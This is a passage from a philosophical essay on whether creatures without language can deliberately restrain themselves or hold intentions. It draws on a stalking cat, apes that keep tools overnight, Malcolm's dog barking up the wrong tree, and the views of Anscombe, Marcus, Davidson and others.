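2. To be aware of an inclination, a creature must be able to think of it as an inclination, and not just be moved by it.
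3. To hold back for a reason, a creature must be able to think of that reason as counting against what it is inclined to do.
4. Only a creature with a language can have thoughts like these.
5. So only a creature with a language can restrain itself deliberately.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is a definition that someone might find too strict. A mother may stop herself from slapping a child and realise only afterwards how close she came, and most of us would still say that she restrained herself. If we widened the definition to include her, perhaps some dogs would meet it too. But that wouldn't show that dogs can do what Paul did, which is the question in dispute.

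Premise 2 seems right about Paul, who recognises what he feels as an urge to hit Neil. It is less plausible for simpler urges. A woman in a long meeting needs the toilet and decides to wait for the break. She is surely aware of the urge, but she may never think of it as an inclination. A house-trained dog that paces by the back door seems to be in much the same condition. One could object that the dog is aware only of a sensation in its bladder, not of an inclination to act on it, but the woman may not be aware of much more than a sensation either.

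Premise 3 says that acting for a reason involves thinking of it as a reason. Steward provides some support for this by noting that we can train a dog but arguably can't get it to see that there are better ways for it to do things, and that we don't ask animals for excuses or justifications because we can't. Hurley, however, argues that animals can have reasons tied to a particular setting, which she calls islands of practical rationality, even though they lack full conceptual abilities. For example, a monkey might leave a piece of fruit alone because a higher-ranking monkey is nearby, yet be unable to use what it knows about rank for any other purpose.

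Hurley thinks an animal acts for a reason only if its behavior depends on how several of its states fit together and it is able to make a mistake, so a useful response isn't enough by itself. But she thinks an animal can meet both conditions without being able to combine each of its thoughts freely with all the others. If she is right, the monkey holds back for a reason without thinking of it as a reason, and premise 3 is false. Someone could still defend a narrower version of the premise, that a creature must think of its reasons as reasons to weigh them as Paul did.

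Premise 4 introduces language, and it is close to lingualism. In *Animal Minds*, Hans-Johann Glock points out that lingualists base their case on what the concepts of belief and intention involve, not on experiments with animals. He also notes that by "language" they mean public languages such as English, not the inner code that many cognitive scientists think the brain uses. So if dogs had such a code, they might be able to represent their own inclinations without having language in the relevant sense.

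The best support for premise 4 may come from what Hampshire says about description. In a passage McIntyre quotes from *Thought and Action*, he says we can always classify a thing in indefinitely many ways. Paul could describe the punch as standing up for himself, as hitting a man whose mother has just died, or as something his niece will remember when she is forty. His decision may depend on which description he thinks of, and words make it easy to move between them. This is a good reason to think that language gives people many more reasons for holding back than they would otherwise have, but not that a creature without language has none.

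Other work bears on the same premise. Donald Davidson argued that a creature needs language even to have beliefs, whereas Anscombe attributed intentions to a cat, though it cannot express them. Psychologists have tested what people can do when they cannot use inner speech. But Hampshire's own remarks support at most the weaker conclusion that restraint requires language when it depends, as Paul's did, on how a person describes what he is about to do.

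### Wanting not to want

Other philosophers give speech a smaller role in their accounts of how people stand back from their urges. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt began from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Paul's desire to hit his brother Neil is first-order because it is a desire to do something. He may also want not to be the sort of man who wants to hit his brother, which is a second-order desire.

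Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions. Someone has a second-order volition if he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. An addict who hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean does have a second-order volition, even if he takes the drug anyway.

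Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions. He put all non-human animals and very young children in this group. A wanton doesn't care which of its desires moves it, but it isn't necessarily stupid or impulsive, and it may reason well about how to get what it wants.

It seems to follow that a wanton could restrain itself deliberately. Suppose Paul has no views about his own desires, but he knows he feels like hitting Neil, and he also wants Neil to lend him money. He keeps his hands in his lap because he wants the loan. He has held back, for a reason, from something he knew he was inclined to do. So even if Frankfurt was right that all dogs are wantons, that alone would not show that no dog restrains itself.

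Second-order volitions require a creature to represent its own desires, but Frankfurt's definition does not require it to do so in words. If a dog could want its fear, rather than its anger, to determine what it did, it would not be a wanton. Its behaviour might not show this, however, since a dog whose fear was merely stronger than its anger would act the same way.

Christine Korsgaard describes an earlier step in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She thinks human beings can turn their attention to their own perceptions and desires, and that this puts them at a distance from them. When Paul notices his urge to hit Neil, he can ask whether it gives him a reason to do so, and he needs an answer before he can go on. In her view, an animal attends to the world and not to its own mind, so it doesn't face the question of whether to act on a desire.

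To have this reflective distance, Paul must be able to represent his motives and also have some idea of what it is for a motive to be a reason. That idea need not involve language, although it is hard to imagine how a creature could ask whether something is a reason if nobody had ever asked it for one. Korsgaard brings in language in a separate argument, which draws on Wittgenstein to claim that reasons, like the meanings of words, are shared and can't be private to one person. Someone could reject that argument and still accept her account of reflection.

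Both accounts describe what happens in a person's mind when the urge comes, but it is often better to have decided beforehand. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to resist inclinations he expects to have later. If Paul knows what Neil is like, he may resolve on the way to lunch not to let Neil provoke him. On Holton's account, Paul shows weakness of will if he gives up this resolution too readily, and strength of will if he keeps to it when that takes effort.

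Holton thinks it is often a mistake to reconsider a resolution once the temptation arrives. When Neil makes his remark, punching him suddenly seems like a good idea, and if Paul reconsiders now, his anger will affect his judgement. He does better to remind himself of the resolution without reopening the question. He is still restraining himself deliberately, because he is aware of the urge and has the resolution as a reason, but he deliberates very little at the table. Anyone watching him, or even recording his thoughts, might see something much like trained inhibition. But Paul has settled the matter himself and could reopen it if, say, Neil picked up a knife.

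To make a resolution, one has to represent a desire that one doesn't have yet. Holton's definition doesn't require words for this, and a creature might manage it by picturing the situation. But noticing an urge one already has is not enough. A dog that feels like snapping now may be aware of the urge in some way. It is much harder to believe that on Monday it could prepare itself for how it will feel when the vet comes on Friday.

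### The power to refrain

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) and elsewhere, Helen Steward argues that agency is a two-way power, which means that an agent who can do something can also refrain from doing it then. A stone rolling down a hill has no such power, and neither does a person falling off a roof, but she thinks many animals do. When a cow wanders across a field, Steward suggests, it need not have moved in just that way or at just that time, even given everything that had happened before.

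An earlier paper, also called *Animal Agency* (2009), explains what this involves. Steward proposes that an agent can move something we think of as its body, has some kind of subjective point of view, and has at least simple states such as wanting, seeing and trying. It also settles some things about how its body moves that earlier events had not already fixed. She does not include beliefs, and points out that we can say a cockerel wants shade or is trying to get nearer to the hens without saying it believes anything. An agent can also act by keeping still, as a child does when playing musical statues.

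If Steward is right, a creature can refrain without having language, but there are limits to what an animal can refrain from. She says that cows aren't free to decide not to graze, and that animals in general can't forgo the activities instinct prescribes, although they have some freedom over the details. A cow could pass up one clump of grass for another. Perhaps an untrained terrier is likewise free to choose when and where it bites a hand that hurts it, but not whether to bite. The trained terrier doesn't bite at all, but it isn't obvious that the terrier, rather than its trainer, settled that.

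Having the power to refrain is also different from showing restraint. A cow that goes left around a tree could have gone right, but if it had no inclination to go right, it didn't hold itself back. Steward's view therefore answers people who think that animals can do only what their circumstances make them do, but it doesn't address the argument from language. It also depends on a claim about causation that many philosophers reject, that what an agent settles is neither determined in advance nor a matter of chance. Steward acknowledges that this claim needs more explanation. Hampshire, by contrast, believed that people could form their intentions by reasoning even if science found a cause for every one of them.

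### Restraint out of habit

One could also question the contrast between Paul and the terrier because people seldom do what Paul did. Most adults who hear an insult at lunch don't notice and then reject an urge to hit someone. Their parents and teachers stopped them from hitting people when they were small, and now hitting doesn't occur to them. Paul himself may have heard insults at ten earlier lunches without having to decide whether to hit anyone.

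Aristotle distinguished a temperate person, who isn't drawn to excessive pleasures, from a self-controlled one, who is drawn to them and resists. He thought the temperate person, who doesn't have to decide, was better, and that people become temperate through practice from childhood. Steward makes a related point about moral responsibility. Many good and even virtuous people hardly ever examine their motives, which counts against the claim that animals can't be responsible because they can't examine theirs. Even Hampshire, as McIntyre presents him, thought that people make practical choices within customs they have picked up by habit.

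Someone who still wants to distinguish people from dogs might look instead at what each can do about its habits. Steward describes such a proposal from the philosophers Mark Rowlands and Albert Musschenga, who think a responsible agent is one who can intervene in its own habits after reflecting on them or learning something new. For example, a woman whose parents taught her never to interrupt may start a job where everyone interrupts and takes silence for agreement. Once she understands this, she can begin to interrupt, even if she feels rude at first. Nobody can explain to the terrier that the new visitor is a vet who needs to hold its collar, and that it may growl if she hurts it.

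This difference is probably real, but people vary a good deal in how far they can do it. A man brought up never to make a fuss may stay seated in a cinema filling with smoke, even though he can smell it and knows what it means.

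## A cat that waits before it pounces

A cat in long grass sees a blackbird on the lawn. It crouches, creeps forward and stops. The bird hops a little further off, and the cat creeps after it and stops again. For a while only the tip of its tail moves, and then it pounces.

The cat seems to have had an aim of its own, and to have waited because waiting would help it catch the bird. Unlike the terrier, it had no trainer to teach it to keep still, and it can't explain its waiting the way Paul can explain his. If the cat did wait for that reason, a creature without language can hold back to achieve something it intends.

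### Having an intention and expressing one

Ludwig Wittgenstein, who taught Anscombe, used such a cat as an example in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 647 he asks what the natural expression of an intention is, and tells the reader to look at a cat stalking a bird, or at an animal that wants to escape. He was arguing against the idea that an intention is a private experience. Aucouturier (2021) explains in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions* that he rejected the idea that each of our intentions might come with something like a particular tickle. Suppose a man says he is ashamed of the intention behind a cruel remark, rather than of the remark. Wittgenstein would ask whether the intention didn't also lie in what the man did, including his tone of voice. The cat's intention would likewise lie in the way it moves toward the bird.

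In section 2 of *Intention*, Anscombe agrees that the cat has an intention but denies that its movements express it. If stalking expressed an intention, she thinks, we could equally say that a car expresses that it is about to stop when its engine stalls. In her view, we can express an intention only by convention, usually in words, though a nod or a pointed finger will do if people have agreed on what it means. She thinks emotions, unlike intentions, have natural expressions.

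Mikel Burley thinks this is a disagreement about the word "express". On his view, a cat can't choose to reveal its intention but can display it without meaning to, and each philosopher had one of these senses in mind. In *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, Duncan Richter replies that Anscombe was pointing out a difference between intentions and emotions, and never denied that a cat's intention shows.

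Aucouturier explains the difference with examples from the French philosopher Jean-Jacques Rosat. A woman who sees a spider may jump and shriek, or she may shout "I'm scared!", which expresses her fear much as the shriek does. But if a friend asks about her plans and she says that she is going to the cinema, no shriek or movement could have replaced her words. She has described something that hasn't happened yet, and if she stays at home, what she said won't have been true. Putting on her coat would have been neither true nor false. On this reading, to express an intention is to describe a future action, and one can't describe anything without a convention. The cat describes nothing, so it expresses no intention, but it may still have one. Hampshire would have disagreed, because he thought that a creature unable to announce its intentions had none.

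### What entitles us to say that the cat intends anything

Anscombe returned to animals in section 47 of her book. When we see the cat crouching and slinking, we naturally ask why it is moving like that, and we answer that it is stalking a bird. "Crouching" describes little more than the position of the cat's body, while "stalking a bird" is a wider description of what the cat is doing by crouching. In the same way, we say that Anscombe's man at the pump is pumping water by moving his arm.

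The wider description isn't enough by itself, because a car that rolls down a hill may also be blocking a drive. Anscombe adds that the cat perceives the bird, and she mentions what the cat does if it catches the bird. A cat that crossed the lawn without noticing the bird might get closer to it, but wouldn't be stalking it. She makes a similar point about a dog that smells meat on the other side of a door, scratches round the edges and snuffles along the bottom. The dog is trying to get at something it knows, or at least believes, is there.

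Anscombe thinks people act intentionally only under certain descriptions. Someone may intentionally sit down on a chair without intentionally sitting on his neighbour's hat, which is on it. The obvious difficulty is how this can apply to a bird, which has no descriptions. She answers with the example of a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed, when someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a glue for trapping birds. The bird meant to land on the twig and didn't mean to land in glue, although there was only one landing. We can say this without supposing that the bird has any thoughts about descriptions, because we supply the descriptions.

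Her readers disagree about what makes some of these descriptions right and others wrong. Richard Moran and Martin Stone, in *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* (2017), treat words as most important. They argue that a spoken intention does something no natural behaviour can, because other people can contradict it and compare it with what the speaker does next. If a man says he is painting the wall but has forgotten to dip his brush, he is making a mistake by his own account. They allow that we may simply see him making this mistake, but only because we grasp a description he could have given if asked what he was doing. In a note, they say that a cat's movements indicate only what the cat actually goes on to do.

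What an animal goes on to do isn't always what it intended. Richter objects that an animal may walk into a baited trap and get caught, though its earlier movements indicated that it was after the bait. Martin Gustafsson makes a more general objection. If only words could fix what counts as a mistake, nothing would make it true that a bird stuck in glue had wanted the seed rather than the glue. The bird can't correct us, as a person can, when we misdescribe what it is trying to do, so our talk of its intentions would be a story we had made up.

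Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, gives his own explanation of why Anscombe wouldn't call stalking an expression of intention. He distinguishes behaviour that is itself a step toward a goal from utterances, which typically aren't. Creeping forward brings the cat nearer to the bird, but a man who says "I'm going to catch that bird" gets no nearer by saying it. The man may also be lying, whereas creeping can't be a lie about what the creeper is trying to do. If I walk toward the museum to make you think I am going there, my walk is part of carrying out a real intention to deceive you, not an expression of an unreal intention to visit the museum.

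In a later paper, *Anscombe's Bird, Wittgenstein's Cat* (2016), he uses biology to decide which description of an animal's behavior is right. As Richter reports the argument, catching birds is good for cats, so we can say that the cat is after the bird, and glue gets in the way of what birds need, so we can say that the bird didn't mean to land in it. Richter thinks this requires too much. A dog may obviously be trying to eat a bar of chocolate even though chocolate is bad for dogs, and we can see that a bird is pecking at seed without knowing what kind of bird it is. He thinks we can often just see what an animal is trying to do.

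Richter is surely right about the chocolate, but we learn less by looking when an animal is keeping still. A cat on a windowsill may stare at a blackbird for ten minutes with its ears forward because it wants to catch the bird, or because it finds blackbirds interesting to watch. To tell which, we would have to see what the cat does when someone opens the window, and it would help to know about cats in general and this cat in particular. So an animal's intention is hardest to see in the cases that matter most for restraint.

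### Does the cat know that it is stalking?

In *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, Eric Marcus asks what language adds to intention if creatures can already act intentionally without language. One natural answer is that people have practical knowledge and animals don't. Practical knowledge is Anscombe's term for knowing what you are doing without observing yourself. Hampshire and Hart similarly thought that people know what they have decided to do without consulting evidence.

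Marcus thinks this is a mistake. On Anscombe's account, practical knowledge is part of what makes an action intentional. If cats had none, the word "intentionally" would have a different sense when we say that cats act intentionally, and Anscombe didn't think it did.

Marcus also argues directly that the cat knows what it is doing. The right ventricle of the heart pumps blood into an artery in order to pump it to the lungs. It can fail at this job, but we aren't tempted to say that it intends anything, because it doesn't do the job in light of anything it knows. The cat, by contrast, slinks when it could scramble and takes a route that keeps it out of the bird's sight, and it does both because it is stalking. Marcus holds that a creature can act in light of a fact only if it knows the fact. The cat acts in light of the fact that it is stalking the bird, so it knows that it is, although it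 can't say so.

One could object to the last step. Perhaps the cat slinks because it wants the bird and is responding to facts about it, such as where it is and which way it is facing, in which case the cat wouldn't need to know anything about its own action. Suppose the bird disappears behind a shed and the cat goes round the other side to meet it. The cat might do this because it remembers the bird and still wants it, even though it looks as if the cat is keeping track of what it is doing.

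Marcus also relies on Anscombe's remark that the cat can't give expression to any knowledge of its own action, which he takes to imply that it has such knowledge. The remark is weak support for this. If I say that I can't show you any letters from my grandfather, I haven't implied that there are any. Aucouturier says that what the dog at the door knows is not practical knowledge, but this needn't conflict with Marcus, because knowing that there is meat behind the door is different from knowing that one is trying to get at it.

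### An intention that nobody has acted on yet

If Marcus is right, people and cats both act intentionally and know what they are doing, but they differ in what they can intend while doing nothing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), following Anscombe, calls an intention for the future "pure" when the person has not yet done anything about it. For example, a man decides on Sunday evening to apologise to his sister the following weekend, then goes to work for three days without thinking about her. On Wednesday he still intends to apologise, and he will have had that intention even if he dies on Thursday without acting on it.

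Marcus, following Gustafsson, thinks that a cat can't be in this position. Its intention to catch a bird exists only in what it does to catch the bird. This doesn't mean that the intention is just movement, or that it depends on success. Marcus says that a cat someone is restraining near a mouse can still intend to catch the mouse, because it would presumably still be struggling or waiting to pounce. He counts waiting and hiding as things an animal does, so the cat would be doing something in order to catch the mouse even if it failed.

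Now suppose the cat goes limp and starts to purr. Marcus would have to say that it no longer intends to catch the mouse, whereas a prisoner who goes limp in his guards' hands might be as determined as ever to escape on Thursday. A harder case is a cat that a vet has paralysed but left awake. It can't struggle, and it isn't clear that it is waiting, but it seems odd to say that its aim disappeared when its muscles stopped working. Marcus could reply that the cat is still trying, or that it would struggle if it could. But if a readiness to struggle is enough for intention, then an animal's intention can exist for a time without any behaviour, and the difference between animals and people is how long such an intention can last.

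He explains the contrast by the nature of human intention, which he thinks is a judgment that something is to be done. People still hold their judgments when they aren't thinking about them, as the man who means to apologise presumably goes on believing that his sister lives in Leeds. Because a person can put the judgment into words, he can also examine whether it is right. On this view, a cat makes no such judgments, so it has an aim only while it is pursuing it.

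This affects how aims relate to means, a topic that takes up a large part of Marcus's paper. Stephen Finlay, whom Marcus quotes, thinks that nobody can ever intend an end without intending what he believes to be the necessary means to it. Christine Korsgaard thinks that a person can, but only if he is being irrational. Marcus sides with her and gives the example of Alan, a graduate student who has worked on his dissertation for ten years. A department has offered him a wonderful job if he can defend it next semester, which requires submitting it in the morning. At three o'clock he is so overwhelmed by frustration that he pours a pot of coffee over his laptop, which holds the only copy. Alan lost sight of an aim he still had, since it is hard to believe that he had stopped wanting the job or had forgotten that he needed the file.

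According to Marcus, a cat can't act against its own aim. If it knows that catching the bird requires slinking now and doesn't slink, it is no longer trying to catch the bird. A person usually takes the means to his ends because he understands that he can't achieve the ends without them. When rage or distraction clouds this understanding, he may act against his own aim. A cat has no such understanding to cloud, and its means fit its aims because its aims exist only in what it does. It may be drawn two ways, but Marcus thinks that at worst it will waver or be reluctant. It won't set one aim aside for later while a conflicting aim governs what it does.

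He acknowledges that he has given no argument that animals lack this understanding. His view also faces an objection about humans. According to a review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Moran and Stone take Anscombe to share Thompson's view that to intend something is already to be under way with it. If that view is right, the man who means to apologise has already begun, in some very thin sense, and the cat isn't alone in having intentions only while it is under way. But being under way while asleep or at work would still differ from being under way by creeping through the grass.

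Richter doubts that Anscombe meant to distinguish two kinds of intention. When she discussed the bird and the glue, she said that the bird's lack of language "has no bearing on this". But she was explaining how one landing can be both intentional and unintentional, and a bird could be like us in that respect yet unable to intend anything it wasn't already doing. Richter himself says that it makes no sense to attribute an intention to an animal if its behaviour doesn't reveal it.

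McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, describes Anscombe's argument that the notion of intentional action would be very thin if people only ever intended to do what they were doing at the moment, and never had a further aim in doing it. The cat does have a further aim, because it crouches in order to catch the bird. It lacks only the intention for the future, so we attribute less to it than to a person, but what we attribute isn't thin in the way that worried Anscombe.

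### Holding back the pounce

A cat waiting in the grass is holding back from pouncing, but it seems wrong to say that it is restraining an intention to pounce. The cat intends to catch the bird, and pouncing now would scare the bird away. Staying still is part of catching the bird, just as leaving the oven door shut is part of baking a cake. McGinn quotes a remark in which Wittgenstein allows for this by asking whether abstaining from movement can be voluntary.

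The cat may still be holding back an inclination. If it is so keen to leap that its hindquarters quiver, yet it keeps its paws on the ground, then something is checking its tendency to pounce, and the checking serves its goal. Or the cat may have no tendency to pounce until the bird comes within a certain distance, which triggers the pounce. In that case, like a set mousetrap, it holds nothing back while it waits. We would have some reason to prefer the first account if the cat crept closer to an alert bird than to one busy with a worm, and leapt at once when a bird it had been watching was about to fly.

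Even then, the cat's restraint might not be deliberate in the sense that Paul's was. The cat would have to be aware of being inclined to pounce, and Marcus's argument doesn't establish that. On Marcus's account, the cat knows that it is stalking, but knowing what it is doing is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that it feels like doing something else.

Paul also gave something up, because he didn't hit Neil at all. The cat, by contrast, waits so that it can pounce successfully in a moment. A boxer who waits for his opponent to drop his guard is likewise holding back a punch in order to land a better one. We would probably call him patient, but we wouldn't praise him for restraining himself from hitting people.

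To resemble Paul, the cat would have to hold back for a reason that counted against catching the bird. Suppose a large dog walks onto the lawn, and the cat stays in the grass until the dog has gone. The cat may have stopped intending to catch the bird when the dog appeared, and begun again afterwards. It may have wavered between the bird and its own safety. Or it may have intended to catch the bird the whole time and put this off until the dog left. Marcus allows the first two descriptions. He can allow the third only if the cat was waiting for its chance, because then it was still doing something towards catching the bird.

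This makes his claim hard to test. If one of the dogs that Call and colleagues studied had lain down near the forbidden food and eaten it as soon as the experimenter left the room, it would be unclear whether the dog had been lying in wait or had just lain there and then noticed that she had gone. If we count every quiet interval as waiting, no animal could be a counterexample, so the word ought to have a more definite meaning. An animal that is waiting for something should stay where it can notice it, watch or listen for it, and be hard to distract. A cat that goes indoors, sleeps on a radiator and comes back at dusk hasn't been waiting for the bird. A good counterexample to Marcus would therefore be an animal that began pursuing an aim, turned to other things or went to sleep, and still had that aim.

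### Apes that keep a tool overnight

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, who also led the study of dogs and forbidden food, reported something close to this in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They worked with bonobos and orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get a reward out of an apparatus. In the first experiment, the apes could see the apparatus but couldn't get at it. Only some of the tools lying in the room would work. After a few minutes the apes had to move to a waiting room, and a keeper cleared away everything they had left behind. An hour later they could go back and use the apparatus. To get the reward, an ape therefore had to take a suitable tool, keep it for an hour while it was no use, and bring it back.

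The apes did this more often than if they had been carrying things about at random, although they also often failed. In a second experiment, two of the apes faced a delay of fourteen hours. They took the tool away in the evening, slept, and brought it back in the morning. In a third, the apparatus was hidden while the apes were choosing, and they could still succeed.

Perhaps the apes had just come to like the useful tools because they had got food with them before. Mulcahy and Call tried to rule this out with different apes, which also got a reward for bringing back the right tool but had no apparatus to use it on. If apes carry tools only because tools have gone with food, these apes should have done about as well as the others, but they did worse.

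The apes may have wanted the reward all along, so the study doesn't prove that they foresaw a desire they didn't yet have. But that matters less for Marcus's claim, because the man who means to apologise at the weekend may also already wish on Sunday that he had apologised. The claim depends on whether the ape kept its aim overnight, while it was asleep and doing nothing about the apparatus.

Taking the tool from the test room was a step toward the reward, so the ape had already begun to act on its intention. Still, it would have put its aim aside for the night, which Marcus says animals can't do. He could reply that the aim ended when the ape fell asleep, and that in the morning the ape saw the tool, remembered the apparatus and formed the same aim again. The published results don't exclude this, because the ape would pick up the tool and carry it back whether it had kept its aim or formed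 it again.

One way to separate them would be to see whether the aim affected what the ape did in between. A woman who intends to catch the seven o'clock train tomorrow won't agree to have breakfast with a friend at seven, even if she isn't thinking about the train when the friend invites her. Her intention gives her a reason to turn down plans that conflict with it. Suppose the apes' sleeping quarters contained something they could prise open with the tool, but only by breaking the tool. If an ape used other sticks for this and spared the tool it needed in the morning, it would be hard to maintain that the ape had no aim until it saw the apparatus again. It might still just have thought of the apparatus when it chose the sticks, so one would want to see this happen repeatedly, and with different tools.

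Birds that store food are weaker counterexamples. Raby and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, found that jays stored more food in a place where they had learned they would be hungry the next morning. But once a jay has hidden a nut, it needs no aim during the night, because the nut stays where it is. Storing the nut may not require foresight either. Amodio and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, tested whether jays of a different species were planning or merely storing more food wherever it had been scarce. Each hypothesis predicted a different pattern of storing, but the Eurasian jays followed neither and spread the food about evenly.

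Marcus says in a note that the line he wants to draw between two forms of agency needn't fall between human beings and everything else, so an ape that really kept an aim overnight could be on our side of it. But he also says that an animal can't separate an aim from what it is doing now because it can't put things into words. Like the cat, the apes in this study had no words. If one of them kept its aim while it slept, Marcus might be right that there are two forms of agency, but he would be wrong that it takes language to get from one to the other.

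## A dog barking up the wrong tree, and what "intention" means

A dog chases the neighbours' cat toward an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog doesn't notice. It rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, told this story in a 1972 lecture called "Thoughtless Brutes". He thought the people at the window would almost certainly be right, and remarked that the dog was barking up the wrong tree.

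The people at the window also credit the dog with an aim. A dog that thought there was a cat in the oak but had no interest in cats might not bark. To explain the barking, they must suppose that this dog wants the cat and has gone to the oak to get it. So an argument that dogs have no beliefs would also count against their having intentions, including any intention not to bite.

### Thinking something and having the thought

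Malcolm was answering Descartes, who held that animals don't think because they never put words or other signs together to declare what they think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Descartes meant thoughts that occur to someone at a particular moment. Malcolm agreed that a dog has no thoughts of this kind but denied that it therefore thinks nothing.

A woman may slow down before a shaded bend in January because she thinks the road is icy there, even if she is talking to her son about his homework and the ice never crosses her mind. She thinks that the road is icy without, at that moment, having the thought that it is. Similarly, Malcolm's dog thinks that the cat is up the oak, but it would be odd to say that this thought had struck it.

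Paul, the man who didn't hit his brother at lunch, had a thought about his niece and could have told us when he had it. The terrier that no longer snaps may think that a snap would bring the newspaper, much as the driver thinks that the bend is icy, although no such thought ever occurs to the dog. But Malcolm relied heavily on what people would naturally say, and people also say that a car doesn't want to start on cold mornings. Someone who doubts that dogs think will ask why we should take what people say about the dog literally, but not what they say about the car.

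### Davidson's case against the dog

Donald Davidson used Malcolm's story to argue for lingualism, mainly in the essays "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). He also gave at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think". He added that he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts.

One of Davidson's arguments concerns how we describe the tree. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it may be the tree that the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Such questions do make sense when we ask them about people. A man may believe that his dentist is rich without believing that the winner of last year's marathon is rich, if he doesn't know that they are the same person. So whether a report of a person's belief is true can depend on how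 we describe what the belief is about. If nothing about the dog makes one description of the tree better than another, perhaps we aren't reporting a belief when we say what it thinks.

Davidson also argued that a creature can't have one belief without having many others. To believe that the cat is up a tree, the dog needs some idea of what a tree is. He thought it could hardly have that idea without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is essential, but a creature that had none of them wouldn't be thinking about trees. He didn't see how anything a dog did could show that it had such beliefs.

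These two arguments mostly weaken our confidence in what we say about the dog. Davidson's main argument is supposed to show that the dog has no beliefs at all. Its premises are that a creature can't have a belief without the concept of belief, and can't have that concept without a language.

Davidson used an example about surprise to support the claim that believing requires the concept of belief. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. If he is surprised, and not merely startled, he notices that his earlier belief was wrong, so he has a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that any creature with beliefs must be open to surprises like this. *Donald Davidson*, a university reading guide to "Rational Animals", illustrates the point with the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. A male wasp tries to mate with the lip. According to the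 guide, the wasp has no mistaken belief, because it has no belief at all and "just does what it does". A man who did something similar could find out what he had done and be very embarrassed.

Davidson used an analogy with surveying to argue that the concept of belief requires language. Someone fixed to one spot can tell what direction a thing is in, but needs a bearing from a second place to work out how far away it is. Similarly, Davidson thought, a creature on its own just responds to whatever is in front of it. Two creatures that respond to the same thing and to each other can find that their responses differ, which gives them a use for the idea that one of them is wrong. The reading guide gives the example of two small monkeys that scream when they see lions. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other sees an example of a mistake. Davidson thought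 the monkeys would have the idea of a mistake only if they could communicate about what they saw, and that this required a language.

If he was right, Malcolm's dog doesn't believe that the cat is up the oak, and it doesn't intend to catch the cat either, since that intention would require beliefs about the cat.

The philosopher Ralf Stoecker goes further and claims that, strictly speaking, animals only behave and never act. He admits there are strong reasons to think that animals act, and he tries to explain why it is so natural to regard them as agents. But the account of action he finds most attractive excludes them. Davidson's theory of action has the same consequence, because it counts something as an action only if the agent does it intentionally under some description, so a creature without intentions cannot act.

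One could also use the cat's behavior to question the theory. A cat that creeps along behind a hedge to keep out of a blackbird's sight seems to be doing something. If a theory implies that it isn't, the theory may have been designed with only people in mind. Stoecker would need to convince us that his theory is better supported than the observation about the cat. Explaining why we are tempted to call the cat an agent doesn't show that we are wrong to do so.

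### Saying roughly what a dog thinks

If we have difficulty stating what a creature thinks, that is a poor reason to conclude that it thinks nothing. We may be unable to say exactly how the dog thinks of the oak and still be quite sure that it thinks the cat is up this tree and not that one, just as a cloud with no exact edge can be over the hill and not over the harbour.

Some philosophers, including John Searle, have taken Davidson to assume that a creature can't think if we can't verify what it thinks. According to *Animal Minds*, Davidson denied this. So the point about the cloud answers his argument about the tree, but not his main argument.

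The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that when we say what a dog believes, we usually aren't trying to say how the dog conceives of anything. A mother may say that her baby wants the remote control without supposing that the baby knows what a remote control is for. She uses her own words to pick out the thing the baby wants, and we could use the word "oak" in the same way when we say what the dog believes. Other philosophers add that experiments could tell us more about how the dog thinks of things. If it barked just as eagerly after someone threw a fur hat into the branches, we would have some reason to say it was thinking of something small and furry rather than a cat in particular.

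Davidson's claim that beliefs come in large numbers also proves less than he wanted. A vet and a four-year-old have very different beliefs about cats, but both can believe that there is a cat in the tree. Davidson could answer that he never required everyone to have the same beliefs. But then the dog may have enough beliefs of its own, for example that cats run away, scratch, and can get to places where dogs can't follow.

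In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Jonathan Bennett (1990) points out that we can infer what an animal thinks from its behaviour only if we know what it wants, and vice versa. Without further limits, we could say that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top. Bennett limits the possible explanations by considering what the animal can sense at the time. He also assumes that its wants stay much the same or change for reasons we can observe, such as a hungry animal having just eaten. An explanation then has to fit many occasions and predict the next one.

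He adds that, roughly, we should credit an animal with a thought about something only if we need to mention that thing to say what the relevant occasions have in common. This fits what he said about thermostats, since a bending strip of metal explains a thermostat's behaviour on every occasion.

The same rule applies to the terrier. If it stands still only when it sees a rolled newspaper, the sight of the newspaper is enough to explain this. But suppose it also stands still when it hears the trainer's car, when a visitor picks up a slipper, and when someone who once hit it with an umbrella walks toward the umbrella stand. The simplest thing these occasions have in common may be the threat of a blow. We would then have some reason to say that the terrier expects to be hit, though less if it had learned to fear each sign separately. A better test would use new signs that it had never met just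 before a blow.

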